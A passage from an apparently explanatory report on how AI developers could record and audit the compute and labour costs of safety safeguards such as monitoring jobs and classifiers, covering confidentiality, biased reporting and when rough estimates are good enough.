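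| Chip-hours by type of chip, for the safeguard and for the work it covers | Together they give the compute overhead |
| The number of systems connected and the security rules that applied | They drive the labour of integration |
| Days added to the release, and what else was holding it up | They separate the safeguard's delay from other delays |

Part of the compute data could come from the job log that Dean and Larsen propose. In their design, the entry for each monitoring job points to the workloads it monitors. An auditor could add up the chip-hours for the monitoring jobs and for the workloads, then calculate separate overheads for coding agents, training runs and evaluations. OpenAI has given a single average. Companies would have to record person-hours separately, because the log wouldn't include them.

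Companies would also need to classify work in the same way. Westover and Sheffield want a definition of capabilities work on which reasonable experts would largely agree, and the same test could be used for cost records. Two developers could each classify the same 30 project descriptions. If they disagreed about six, a 10 percent difference between their safety totals would mean little. Anthropic's September disclosure is a start on common methods. Wheatley reports that the company explained how it made its measurements so that other labs could make them too.

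Confidentiality is probably the hardest problem. The records would reveal how many people and chips a developer has and where its models misbehave, and some of this could help a rival build better models. Anthropic removed information from METR's assessment for that reason, and METR found some redactions hard to describe without revealing what they covered. Publishing averages doesn't protect anyone when there are so few contributors. If two companies contribute and the average is 50 person-months, the one that spent 30 can work out that the other spent 70.

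A neutral body could hold the records, as the ISBSG does for ordinary software, and publish only a formula. Another option is to use the outside evaluators that Anthropic plans to embed, who would have access comparable to its internal risk teams'. If the evaluators' organisation also worked inside another developer, it could apply the same definitions at both without showing either company the other's files.

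Companies might also skew the figures. A developer that opposes a new safety law benefits if safety looks expensive, and so does one that wants credit for taking safety seriously. One trying to reassure investors may prefer a low figure. These biases wouldn't average out, because several companies could easily face the same law at the same time. An auditor could limit the problem by choosing which projects to examine and collecting the initial estimates before anyone knows the outcome. Abandoned projects would need particular attention, since they are the easiest to leave out.

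### When a rough figure is enough

Many decisions don't need an accurate estimate. Suppose estimates based on outside records are 2 person-months for one safeguard and 200 for another, each with a log standard deviation of 0.8 and independent errors. The chance that the first takes more work than the second is far below one in a thousand. With a log standard deviation of 1.5 for each, that chance is still about 1.5 percent. If the estimates were 40 and 60 person-months, it would be about 36 percent, even with the smaller errors.

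Rankings should also transfer better than amounts. If B's security rules make all its safety work take twice as long, both estimates are half what they should be, but their order doesn't change. Anthropic's production classifier system, for example, used 3.5 units of compute, compared with 150 for the version that ran a single classifier on everything. If another developer's traffic tripled the first figure and cut the second to a third, the production system would still use only about a fifth as much compute as the single-classifier version.

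A rough figure can do harm when people repeat it without its range, as happened with the €400,000 estimate for the EU's AI Act. It is also a poor basis for a fixed budget. If B set aside 40 person-months based on A's formula, and the system needed 71, the team might cut the hardest tests to stay within budget.

B could instead use the outside estimate to decide whether the system is worth trying, then connect the system to three of the 60 kinds of job and time the work. At A's rate, those three connections would take 1.5 person-months, not counting the core software. If they took 4 person-months, B would have good reason to revise the budget before starting on the other 57.
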